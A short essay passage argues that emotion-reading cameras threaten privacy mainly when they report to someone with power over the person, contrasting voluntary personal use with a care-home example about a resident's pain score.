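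Cameras that read emotions threaten privacy in a way that managers, who have always read faces, do not. A camera can watch everyone all day and keep the results for years, while a manager sees only some of what happens, forgets most of it, and can be read in return. The privacy argument is weaker when someone wants to be read. A man who finds it hard to put his feelings into words might be glad of an assistant that noticed he was getting overwhelmed. If he can switch it off and nobody else sees the results, he keeps control over what others learn, so privacy gives little reason to stop him. The argument counts most heavily against systems that report to someone with power over the person.

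People may want to keep even their pain private. A care home resident with mild dementia may tell her visiting daughter that she feels fine so that her daughter won't worry. A screen above the bed showing a pain score of 7 out of 10 would reveal her pain to her daughter, so the home could send the score to the nurse's phone instead.
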